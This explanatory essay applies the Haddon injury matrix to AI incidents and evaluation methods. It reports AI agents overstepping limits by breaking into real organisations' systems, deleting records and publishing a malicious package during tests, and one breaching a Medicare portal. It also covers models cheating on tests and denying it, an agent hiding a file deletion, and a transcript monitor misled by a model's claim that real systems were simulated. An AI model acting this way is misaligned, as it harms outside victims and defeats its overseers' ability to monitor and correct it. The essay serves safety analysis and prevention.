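Hoffmann, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorts incidents by how the harm came about. She derived six mechanisms from more than 200 incidents and then checked them against her random sample of 200. Three are intentional: a developer builds a system to do harm, a user misuses an ordinary system, or an attacker subverts one. The other three are unintentional: the system makes errors, its human overseers fail to correct it, or a system that works properly does harm because of the setting it is deployed in. She calls this last one "integration harm". Errors by the AI system were the most common mechanism, contributing to 89 of the 200 incidents.

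The matrix does not distinguish intentional harm from accidents, although the remedies differ. A government can ban an app designed to make fake nude images of real people, but it would not ban a general image generator just because a few users abuse it. Integration harm is also hard to identify with a matrix that starts from a harmful action. Chicago's police used ShotSpotter, a system that listens for gunfire. Its alerts led to about 70 dispatches a day, twice as many as before, and officers took longer to reach people who had called the emergency number. Those callers would have waited longer even if every alert had been correct. Hoffmann recommends assessing such effects before deployment and consulting the people who will bear them. Her mechanisms do not separate measures that prevent an incident from those that limit the damage, so they are less helpful with timing.

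Ezell and colleagues look more closely at the vehicle. Their framework divides the causes of an incident into system factors, such as training data and scaffolding; contextual factors, such as the task, the tools and any hostile text the agent reads; and cognitive errors. A cognitive error is a visible failure in observing, understanding, deciding or acting, though they do not claim that AI agents think as people do. An agent adding a payment system to a website might overlook existing code (observation), misunderstand what a subscription is (understanding), build its own form for card details when a safer one is available (decision), or leave out the code that handles errors (action).

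A matrix would record all four as faults in the vehicle, though they need different repairs. In EchoLeak, Copilot may have failed to recognise that the hidden instructions did not come from its user, or it may have recognised this and followed them anyway. Better labelling of outside text might solve the first problem but not the second. Investigators would need the assistant's logs and a record of its reasoning to tell which occurred, and Ezell and colleagues caution that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer. Their framework explains why an incident happened, so it is much less useful for understanding how the host recovers.

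System safety, a branch of engineering that owes much to the engineer Nancy Leveson, is more of a rival to the Haddon matrix. It treats safety as a problem of controlling a whole system, including its managers and regulators. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, applies her work to AI. He argues that accidents can happen even when every part works as its designers intended, and that a chain of events is a poor way to explain them. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) makes a similar criticism of the technical debate over AI safety. Some injury researchers now also doubt simple causal explanations. *From monocausality to systems thinking*, for instance, proposes a systems approach to sports injuries.

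One of Dobbe's examples is Uber's self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The test driver had been looking at her phone. American investigators named her inattention as the probable cause, but they also criticised Uber for poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its drivers and no adequate protection against the complacency that automation encourages. They traced all three to the company's "inadequate safety culture". In a matrix, these would be separate entries. Haddon's arrows between cells could link them, but the matrix doesn't require a planner to check whether several entries have the same origin.

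Leveson also held that systems tend to drift towards higher risk, particularly when organisations try to cut costs. A matrix records safeguards at one point in time, and a safeguard listed in it may decay within a year without anyone updating the cell. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that people inside the organisations responsible for disasters such as the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* often knew of the hazards beforehand and did not act. The history of airbags and children closely fits that description. If Kroll and colleagues are right, identifying a hazard early may be the easier part of writing a standard in time.

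The matrix is still useful alongside system safety, since many countermeasures work without a full account of the causes. System safety is also harder to use, and Dobbe concedes that the flexibility of AI systems makes the necessary models of control difficult to write. But his four conditions for control are a good check on any entry that relies on a person. Suppose a company writes "an employee approves the AI agent's commands" in the social environment column. The employee needs to know which commands to refuse, have the power to stop them, see what the agent is doing in time, and understand what each command would do. If any of these is missing, the approval provides little protection.

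## What does the matrix show about AI incidents that have happened?

In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed four incidents in which Claude broke into real organisations' systems during tests of its hacking ability. The models were meant to attack only fictional targets on a closed network, but the network was open to the internet. Anthropic published two long accounts about six weeks apart. In July it put most of the blame on the test set-up, and in September it also blamed the models. The accounts have enough detail to fill in a whole matrix, and Anthropic's change of mind helps to show how much the result depends on who fills it in.

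### What happened in the tests

To measure hacking ability, a tester gives the model a fictional scenario and asks it to break into a target machine and find a hidden piece of text, the "flag". An outside firm, Irregular, built these tests. The July account, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), explains that the prompts told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. The prompts also set no limits on where to look for the flag. Anthropic had switched off the safeguards that stop its public models from hacking, as testers normally do when measuring what a model can do.

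In September, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers four models and seven test runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work:

- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 lost contact with its target in January 2026. It tried to abandon the task, had no means of doing so, and broke into outside systems. It tried to quit seven more times.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, in four separate runs. Its written reasoning identified the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise. It downloaded user data and deleted records.
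- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model went on to enter a security company's database.
- An unreleased research model could not reach its target, looked for others and broke into one company's system. It stopped once it recognised that the company was real. When Anthropic re-ran the model, it usually carried on, so the stop may have been luck.

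Nobody noticed the incidents at the time. Anthropic began looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 27 July Anthropic wrote to the three organisations it then knew about. The two it could reach had detected nothing. Its search of about 141,000 test runs had missed the January incident, which was discovered in August while staff were gathering records for METR, an independent evaluator that Anthropic had asked to investigate. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

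Meta and Google have confirmed similar events, so the problem is not limited to Claude. CNN reported on Meta's in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026), and The Indian Express reported on Google's in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

### The twelve cells

As in any intrusion by an AI agent, the hosts are the outside organisations and the people whose data they held, the injury agent is the unauthorised access or command, and the vehicle is Claude with its scaffolding. The event starts when the model first attempts an unauthorised action against a real outside system and ends when the model loses access or the run stops.

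A passive measure requires no action from the host, so nearly everything Anthropic does counts as passive, even measures that someone at Anthropic or Irregular has to remember to carry out. The table marks these measures.

"Reported" means that Anthropic described the factor or proposed the measure. The choice of cell and the passive or active label are inferences throughout.

| Cell | Factor at work | One countermeasure | Passive or active |
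|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-event, host | Weak passwords and other basic security gaps (reported) | Close the common gaps (inferred) | Active |
| Pre-event, model | A tendency to press on with a task and explain away warning signs (reported) | Train on impossible tasks and reward the model for stopping (reported) | Passive |
| Pre-event, technical environment | An open internet connection (reported) | Isolate the test machines and check the isolation before each test (reported) | Passive, but testers must check |
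| Pre-event, social environment | A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular (reported) | Have every test partner commit to written practices (reported) | Passive, but partners must comply |
| Event, host | No alarm at the two organisations that Anthropic reached (reported) | Install systems that detect and cut off unusual access (inferred) | Active to install, then automatic |
| Event, model | Safeguards against hacking switched off (reported) | Block harmful actions as the model attempts them, and end the run (reported) | Passive |
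| Event, technical environment | A public repository that passed on the malicious package (reported) | Remove malicious packages automatically (reported) | Passive |
| Event, social environment | Long runs without live monitoring (reported) | Put someone on duty with the power to stop a run (inferred) | Passive, but that person must act |
| Post-event, host | Stolen credentials and deleted records that the victims did not know about (reported) | Change the credentials and restore the records from backups (inferred) | Active |
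| Post-event, model | Written reasoning that described real systems as simulated (reported) | Review the model's actions without its reasoning (reported) | Passive |
| Post-event, technical environment | A first search that missed one set of transcripts (reported) | Keep complete records and scan all of them (reported) | Passive |
| Post-event, social environment | A review that began months later, after another company's disclosure (reported) | Review each test promptly, with a deadline for telling victims (inferred) | Passive, but the developer must act |

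One countermeasure in the table was already in place and worked. The repository's own security systems removed Mythos 5's package in less than an hour, and the removal did not depend on detecting that an AI had written it. Fifteen systems had installed it by then, so the removal limited the damage but did not prevent it.

The model's pre-event cell covers Anthropic's choice between two versions of Mythos 5. Anthropic trained the first on tasks with a legitimate obstacle, rewarding it only for accepting failure. The second version's training left out those tasks and also penalised unnecessary questions to the user. The second version did slightly worse on tests of alignment (how far it behaves as its developers intend), but the gap was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it.

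Anthropic now considers this a mistake made on imperfect information. It has since run an experiment that scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where lower is better, on 12 simulated scenarios run five times each. A half-trained Mythos 5 averaged about 5.2, the finished model 4.1, and a copy that went through more of the stopping exercises 2.8. Anthropic could not find a single root cause of the bias, so the missing exercises explain at most part of it.

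This history also belongs partly in the social environment, since a preference for a more convenient product helped produce the flaw in the model. Haddon's arrows between cells are useful for showing this kind of link.

The event row includes Anthropic's tests of whether various monitors would have stopped the first three incidents it disclosed. The filters on its public models would have blocked all three. A second system, which vets Claude's actions when it works as a programming assistant, would have denied 66 percent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 percent of Opus 4.7's, but only 7 percent of the research model's, perhaps because that run looked so much like an ordinary exercise. Neither system runs during hacking tests, because both would flag too much legitimate work. Anthropic's new live monitors catch the behaviour "reliably", but Anthropic built them after the incidents with this kind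 of failure in mind, so that result is little evidence of how well they would catch failures they were not designed for.

The model's post-event cell can include its written reasoning, which can affect whether a later review detects a problem. A monitor that reads transcripts afterwards flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions, because the monitor, itself an AI model, accepted Mythos 5's written claim that its surroundings were simulated. Without the written reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. Anthropic's staff had made much the same mistake in July, when they relied on what Claude wrote about its beliefs.

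### Ranking five of the measures

The ranking below uses Runyan's criteria, with most weight on effectiveness and equity, and it applies to hacking tests only.

1. **Isolate the test machines.** Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the isolation had worked as intended. Isolation restricts nobody except the testers, and it protects a small clinic as well as it protects a bank. The measure has to include the check before each test, because both companies thought these machines were isolated already.
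2. **Block harmful actions as they happen.** This covers the case where isolation fails. It costs more, and a blocker that is too sensitive ruins the test. The evidence for it comes mostly from replays of known incidents.
3. **Hold test partners to written practices.** Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists them. Partners should confirm that each task is solvable, state which systems are in scope, and phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") and not as claims about the test. All this is cheap. Its effect seems to vary by model, though. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, whereas Mythos 5 stood down only when the evidence that its target was real became unambiguous.
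4. **Train the model to stop.** Training goes wherever the model goes, which no other measure on this list does. But it is also the least dependable. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still did so in 31 and 33 percent. Those rates are probably too high, since the simulation actively tries to provoke bad behaviour and the models may have noticed that it was a simulation. Users may also dislike a model that gives up more readily.
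5. **Get outside organisations to close their security gaps.** They should do this anyway, because human attackers use the same gaps. As a response to these incidents it comes last. It puts the cost on organisations that had no part in the tests, and those with the least money would stay the most exposed.

Stigma hardly separates the five, and neither does feasibility. Anthropic says it has already adopted the first four in some form.

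The order changes outside hacking tests. An AI agent that books travel or does research needs the internet, so nobody can isolate it completely, and blocking and training move to the top. Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, where nothing was misconfigured and the institute had deliberately given it internet access.

### The breach of the Medicare portal

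In the next case, OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, the agent failed to get non-public data from one government institute and turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It broke in and retrieved both public and non-public data. Like the Claude models, the agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards. OpenAI later told the government that it had found no sign of access to patients' records or personal information.

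The damage appears to have been small, and most of the anger was about the delay. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). The delay can be divided into stages using documents tabled in parliament. The dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), and the matrix cells assigned to them are inferences.

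| Stage | Days | Post-event cell |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it (by 12 August) | Up to 54 | Technical environment: how soon anyone searches the records |
| From the internal record to OpenAI's email to the government (10 September) | At least 29 | Social environment: how soon the developer tells the victim |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 9 | Host: how the victim handles a warning |

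OpenAI therefore accounts for 83 of the 92 days. The first stage is partly excusable, since its staff found the breach while reviewing "billions" of runs. The 29 days are harder to defend, because the security team had already recorded the incident and only had to write to the portal's owner.

The host's nine days are the least obvious part of the incident. OpenAI emailed an address meant for security tips from the public. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, has a round-the-clock security centre, but its staff checked this inbox daily and saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the weakness on the fifth day. A phone call from OpenAI or a constantly monitored inbox would have helped. Pearlman (2026) also reported, in *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*, that the breach had exposed gaps in Australia's own cyber defences.

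Earlier notice could not have prevented the break-in, but it would have let Services Australia repair the portal in June or August. Until the portal was repaired, anyone else who found the same weakness could have used it, which shows how a slow response to one incident can leave the conditions in place for the next.

OpenAI has conceded part of this. By early September, while the Medicare breach was still undisclosed, it had said in connection with another incident that its disclosure practices "need to expand", according to CTech. In October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to members of the Australian parliament and described new internal measures, according to White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. The Australian government plans a dedicated AI regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information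 Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). In November the government accepted a recommendation to consider deadlines for reporting such incidents, but this creates no duty yet, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes.

### The Character.AI lawsuits

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play characters. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company in federal court in Florida after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to its chatbots, died by suicide. Other families brought similar cases. The families argued that the company had offered young people a product built to seem human and hold their attention, without adequate protection for a child in distress.

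These claims fall in the left half of the top row. The user's age, his state of mind and his growing attachment to the chatbot go in the host cell, while the human-like characters and the lack of a reliable age check go in the vehicle cell. The technical environment matters much less than it did in the break-ins, because nothing in the network had to fail.

In May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of Garcia's claims to go ahead. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in its design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. This resembles the distinction between vehicle and injury agent. A court may hesitate to hold a company liable for a particular sentence but can still examine why its product let a child have that conversation. The ruling did not decide whether the design caused the death, and the parties agreed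 to settle in January 2026, before a trial could decide that question.

In late 2025 Character.AI stopped people under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Like refusing to hire frail workers in Haddon's factory, this removes the most vulnerable hosts without changing the chatbot. It may well be right for children, but it does nothing for a lonely or suicidal adult, and it works only if the company can tell who is a child. Simply asking users their age relies on teenagers to answer honestly. Properly verifying age avoids that problem but requires every user to give up some privacy.

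A change to the vehicle would protect users of any age. For example, the chatbot could drop its character and refer a user to a crisis line as soon as they mention suicide.

When an AI incident kills someone, the post-event row of the matrix contains almost nothing that can help the victim. Post-event measures can then only help the family and protect other users, whereas a company whose data has leaked can still change its passwords and restore its files. A planner who expects fatal harm therefore has to rely on the first two rows, pre-event and event, however good the reporting rules are.

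### What a list of causes would have missed

Anthropic had already listed causes in July, when it named an open connection, prompts without limits and too little monitoring, and in September it added biased reasoning and recklessness. All of these concern Anthropic, its partner or its models, which is natural because a company looks for what it can fix. The matrix also has a column for the victims, and all three countermeasures in that column of the twelve-cell table are inferences. Anthropic did offer the organisations it reached help with repairs. But anyone filling in the matrix has to consider what the victims needed, while a list of causes can be complete without it.

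The rows also separate similar-sounding measures that a plain list would probably combine. Most responses to these incidents include "better monitoring", which could mean a monitor that blocks an action as the model attempts it or one that reads the transcript the next day. The first can keep the victim's data safe, while the second can only shorten the time before the victim learns what happened.

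Still, a careful investigator could have noticed these things without a grid. As with Uber's test car, the grid also separates faults that share a cause. The unchecked connection, the missing live monitor and the disabled safeguards are in different cells, but all three stemmed from an assumption that a test with only fictional targets was low-risk. Anthropic identified this assumption in July. Its engineers had spent the spring strengthening the company's defences, and it later admitted that this work had not covered tests by third parties.

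The matrix also has no obvious place for the task the model was given. In at least three of the four Claude incidents, the model could not reach its proper target and looked for another way. OpenAI found the same pattern in the Hugging Face case. Its agents behaved worst when they had a possibly impossible task and a lot of time to work on it, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The Medicare agent also moved to the portal after failing elsewhere. A blocked task may be the most useful warning sign in all these cases, but it is not a property of the host, the model, the network or the law, so the analyst has to fit it in wherever possible. The scheme that Ezell and colleagues use has an obvious place for the task among its contextual factors.

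### Would two analysts agree?

An analyst would fill in the matrix differently depending on which of Anthropic's two accounts of the incidents they used. In July, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment, which places the main causes in the matrix's two environment columns. In September, after re-running the models with altered evidence and examining their internal workings, it attributed much of the failure to the model, though it wrote that its own researchers sometimes disagreed. The later account deserves more trust because it rests on more evidence and is less flattering to the company's product.

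*Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026), an outside account, treats the affair as a problem with the supply of tests more than with the models. It counts three breaches at three laboratories that shared a vendor. That reading shifts the emphasis to the social environment column, where a vendor's mistake can affect several developers at once.

Some disagreement is about what belongs in each column, even in older fields. Queensland Health's *Haddon's matrix*, a guide to preventing falls, defines the agent as "what has caused the injury". An analyst who followed it would probably put Claude in that column, and would then not distinguish the model from the harmful action. A road safety matrix in *Cost-effectiveness of strategies to prevent road traffic injuries* lists police enforcement under the human factor, although Haddon put the supervision of workers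 under the environment. An engineer who watches a test could likewise go in either column.

The boundaries between the rows are not firm either. Anthropic's new monitor acts when a model attacks something or unexpectedly finds an internet connection. In the table, responding to an attack is an event measure, while responding to a connection would be a pre-event measure, even though the same software does both. If the event began only when a victim lost data, both would be pre-event measures.

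Two competent analysts would probably list similar countermeasures but put perhaps a third of them in different cells. That figure is a guess, but it would be easy to test by giving two teams the same transcripts and comparing their grids. The disagreement does little harm to a group that wants ideas, since a measure works equally well whichever cell it is in. It matters more when someone uses the grid to decide who has to act. If most of the countermeasures are placed under the technical environment, Irregular has to fix a network, whereas if most are placed under the model, Anthropic may have to retrain a product it is already selling.

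## Can tests and scenarios take the place of recorded injuries?

Health planners have used the Haddon matrix for emergencies that had not happened. *The Application of the Haddon Matrix to Public Health Readiness* (Barnett, Balicer and colleagues, 2005) fills in the matrix for two invented disasters in Maryland. One was an outbreak of SARS, a severe lung infection, and the other was a "dirty bomb", an explosive that scatters radioactive material.

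In the SARS scenario, a businessman who caught the disease in Taipei takes a domestic flight with faulty ventilation. Five days later there are 90 confirmed cases and 20 deaths. Cable television reports the outbreak before officials issue a press release, and anxious callers flood the emergency line. In the bomb scenario, a van explodes beside a crowded concert on 4 July and kills 300 people at once. No one reports until 8 July that three gauges containing radioactive caesium have gone missing from a building site.

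Barnett and colleagues filled in a matrix for each disaster and marked the entries a health department could act on. They listed protective equipment for hospital staff under the physical environment in the pre-event row. Risk communication, which means telling staff and the public about the danger and what to do, appears in all three rows of both matrices. A department that prepares for it is therefore readier for either disaster.

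Barnett and colleagues already knew from the 2003 SARS outbreaks that hospitals had paid too little attention to protective equipment, so identifying that problem with the matrix is weaker evidence for the method than it looks. The dirty bomb scenario is a fairer test, although explosions and radiation had each injured many people separately. The paper proposes a planning tool but does not measure whether it reduces harm or compare it with an ordinary checklist.

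The agent column has no marked entries for either disaster. A health department cannot make a virus less contagious or shorten the half-life of caesium, so it has to work on people and their surroundings.

### An AI harm nobody has recorded

Suppose an AI agent, blocked while doing another task, breaks into an electricity company's control systems and cuts off the power to a city. Nobody appears to have recorded such a case. The hosts are the company and its customers, and the injury agent is the unauthorised command. The event lasts from the first such command until the company regains control of its systems.

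The entries below are inferences. "Firm" means experience with storms, equipment faults or human hackers supports the measure. "Doubtful" means its effect depends on how the model behaves, or on an arrangement nobody has tried for this purpose.

| Phase | Host | Vehicle (the AI agent) | Technical environment | Social environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-event | Close known security gaps (firm) | Train the model to stop when a task is blocked (doubtful) | Keep power controls off networks that AI agents can reach (firm) | Have an employee approve each AI agent's access (doubtful) |
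| Event | Switch hospitals to generators (firm) | Block dangerous commands as the agent attempts them (doubtful) | Fit equipment that rejects commands outside safe limits (firm) | Keep an emergency line between AI developers and power companies (doubtful) |
| Post-event | Restore power by hand, following a rehearsed plan (firm) | Stop every copy of the agent and cancel its passwords (doubtful) | Keep logs that the agent cannot alter (firm) | Set a deadline for the developer to report what happened (doubtful) |

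The six firm entries would be worth having even if no AI agent ever attacked a power company. Barnett and colleagues recommend starting with measures like these, which help in several kinds of emergency.

Every entry in the vehicle column is doubtful. The comparison with SARS fails here because a developer can change its model, whereas a health department can't change the virus. It would be a pity to lose that advantage for lack of evidence, and since there are no incidents to provide it, the evidence has to come from tests.

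A scenario also includes only what its author thinks of. Anthropic and Irregular both believed their test machines were isolated, and a planner who shares such a belief will not write a scenario in which it is false.

### What makes a crash test predictive

A crash test can predict injuries because researchers know roughly how much force a body can take, from work such as De Haven's on survivable falls, and because steel and bone obey the same physics in the laboratory as on the road. The test also has to resemble the crash. NHTSA's airbag test used a dummy of an average-sized man, so it did not reveal the danger to a child close to the dashboard.

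AI developers call their tests "evaluations". To meet the same conditions, an evaluation would need to have an agreed threshold of harm, give a stable result, and resemble real use.

### How much cheating is too much?

The security startup Gray Swan launched a public record of its safety tests on 1 December 2026. One test measures "reward hacking", in which an AI agent cheats to complete a task. In one example from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

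In one respect, testing an AI agent is better than crash testing a car, because the tester can watch the agent take a harmful action, such as deleting a file or breaking into a copy of a company's network. A crash test measures only the force on a dummy, and researchers must estimate the injury using studies of human tolerance.

It is harder to decide what rate of cheating is acceptable, because no body of research connects these rates to damage the way the early crash researchers connected deceleration to injury. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated on this test, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8 percent, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent of runs. Faisal gives 62.8 percent for another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash.

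The rates are also a poor measure of severe harm. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes the claim in its title, which is about settings where the stakes are higher. The claim has some support. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian report on Gray Swan's results, Anthropic found in August that models which had learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour. A high cheating rate is therefore a bad sign, but a model with ten times the rate is not necessarily ten times as likely to cut off a city's power.

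For self-harm after conversations with a chatbot, even the unit of measurement is uncertain. A tester can count the messages in which a chatbot agrees with a user's despair, but nobody knows how many it takes to endanger someone, and the number surely differs from one user to another.

Developers have set some thresholds of their own, which tend to measure ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, says that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model at that level, given the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The level shows how much damage the model could do, which matters a lot when choosing precautions, but not how often it will do any.

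In November OpenAI proposed that developers adopt a shared series of thresholds and show at each one that their safeguards are adequate. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the plan, notes that the plan does not specify the exact threshold or how a developer would pass.

### Does the result hold still?

A crash test is expensive and destroys the car, but another car of the same design should do about as well. An AI model, by contrast, can answer the same question correctly on one try and wrongly on the next.

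*Humanity's First Exam*, by Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), measured this inconsistency in 18 models. It used 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, written in groups of four close variants. The best five models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try, but averaged 85.8 percent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and related questions.

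Simple arithmetic explains much of a drop like this. If a model is right 97 percent of the time and its errors are independent, the chance of four correct answers in a row is 0.97⁴, or about 89 percent. The chance of at least one correct answer in four is 1 − 0.03⁴, or almost 100 percent. A safety regulator needs something like the first figure, but a developer who wants to show what a model can do will naturally report something like the second.

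The exam probably understates the models' general reliability, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of five earlier models got wrong in trial runs. It also tests single answers, not long tasks with tools. Even so, its results are a good reason to distrust any safety test that uses each question only once.

Averages can also hide a serious weakness. A mean of 0.8 percent over 25 scenarios could come from an agent that cheats in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. A customer whose work resembles that one scenario would see much more cheating than the average suggests. According to Faisal, Gray Swan runs each variant of a scenario five times. An agent that cheats in 5 percent of runs has a 77 percent chance of not cheating in any of those five (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77).

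Small changes in the wording of a test's instructions also affect the results. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes how the security company Dreadnode tested 22 models on 23 hacking exercises, using three versions of the instructions. With the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5 percent of the exercises on average, but only 26.1 percent without cheating. Some looked up published solutions, and others found the answer in the test system's files.

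Dreadnode then told the models to solve the exercises legitimately. The strictest instructions listed forbidden methods and threatened automatic failure. The share of runs with cheating fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, so most of the measured cheating depended on the instructions. Eight models still passed some exercises by cheating, and the remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test system. Four models cheated more after a warning, but this may be partly luck, since 1,518 runs allow only one for each combination of model, exercise and instructions.

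The measuring instrument is also a problem, as it was with the test dummy that the Sixth Circuit rejected. Testers of AI agents usually rely on a person or another AI model to spot cheating, and *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) warns that both can be unreliable. Kouremetis cites an earlier audit by NIST, the American standards agency, that found cheating in only 0.3 percent of the records of a similar hacking test. Asking the models doesn't help much. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute caught all five models it tested cheating on hacking tasks, and that most would not admit it.

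Efroni's remedy is to plant a known loophole in each task so that a program can detect whether the agent used it. This is about as objective as a test can be, and two laboratories should get comparable counts from it. But it measures only whether the agent uses the loopholes testers planted.

Even a perfect test would measure only one version of one model. Gray Swan found that Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6 percent of runs, more than twice as often as Gemini 4 Neon, from the same family. Testers therefore have to start again with each release, and new abilities may bring new ways to fail. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have to document a structured argument for safety before continuing certain kinds of training. It concedes that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard because of the "emergent complexity" at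 each new level of ability.

AI testers have a great advantage over NHTSA because they can repeat a test thousands of times. Repetition gives only limited help with rare failures, however. If a tester sees no severe failure in *n* independent runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at the usual 95 percent confidence level. After 3,000 clean runs, that upper limit is one in a thousand. An AI agent that does a million tasks a day could therefore still fail severely about a thousand times a day.

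### Does the test resemble real use?

Most evaluations test an agent alone, but companies increasingly use agents in teams. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on this difference with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. The rate was 94 percent among agents that saw the cheat accepted and 34 percent when an AI reviewer had rejected it.

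Agents continued to cheat on a new problem, even with no record of anyone else's attempts. The rate was 70 percent among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32 percent among those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

A company therefore learns little about a team of agents from a low score in a solo test. This is the same problem as with airbags, and a tester can fix it the same way, by adding the missing situation to the test.

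A harder problem is that a model may recognise the test. Cars usually cannot, though in 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. An AI model does not need to be programmed to detect tests, because it reads its surroundings as part of its work. A made-up company with an oddly convenient weakness may reveal that the scenario is a test.

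If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the result will be too favourable. The error can also go the other way. In Anthropic's break-ins, Claude attacked real organisations while treating them as part of an exercise, and in the later simulation Mythos 5 may have behaved badly because it noticed that nothing was real. A tester who knows only that a model suspected a test therefore can't tell whether to raise or lower the score.

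Making the test more realistic reduces the suspicion but can put outsiders at risk. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, by Stokel-Walker, describes a British evaluation in which agents took unauthorised actions online. Track tests of cars avoid this risk because the car stays on the track.

A better check would compare a model's test results with its behaviour in use. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* provides some of the data for this. It contains 3,607 public reports by users whose AI agents misbehaved, and an AI classifier rated 121 of them (3.4 percent) as severe. Nobody has verified the reports. The collection also doesn't include the number of tasks that went well, so we cannot use it to calculate a failure rate to compare with Gray Swan's.

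The kinds of complaint are still informative. Overeagerness, where the agent does more than the user wanted, appears in 43.4 percent of the reports, and reward hacking in only 6.0 percent. Testers may be concentrating on a minor problem, or users may seldom notice reward hacking because a successful cheat looks like finished work.

Developers could settle this better than anyone because they have records of what their agents do for customers. They could count how often several models cheat per thousand tasks and check whether the models rank in the same order as in Gray Swan's test. If the order matches, the test is useful even when the percentages differ.

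### The model OpenAI held back

Evaluations can already change a release decision before anyone is hurt. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception. Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) reports that it was also willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back.

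This is the clearest example so far of a test result taking the place of an injury record. A company gave up a planned product because of its own tests, although no one was known to have been harmed. It acted despite the weaknesses of evaluations, and it could judge the model too risky without an exact threshold.

But OpenAI both set the standard and judged whether the model met it. The decision also could not be confirmed by how the model behaved with customers, because they never used it. Regulators face the same difficulty with any measure that prevents harm.

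The later GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest cheating rate on Gray Swan's list. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, which makes its result better evidence than a developer's own test result. However, cheating on tasks is only part of what worried OpenAI about the earlier model.

A model can still harm outsiders if it is withheld from the public. The OpenAI agent that broke into the Medicare portal was internal. A test before release comes too late to prevent harm during training or testing. Jain said that development should be safe whether a model is inside the company or with users.

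### Which barriers work without understanding the model?

If tests of the model are unreliable, a regulator might prefer measures that don't depend on them. In pasteurisation, one of Haddon's examples, a dairy similarly heats all its milk, whichever microbes are in it. An inspector can check the work with a thermometer and a clock.

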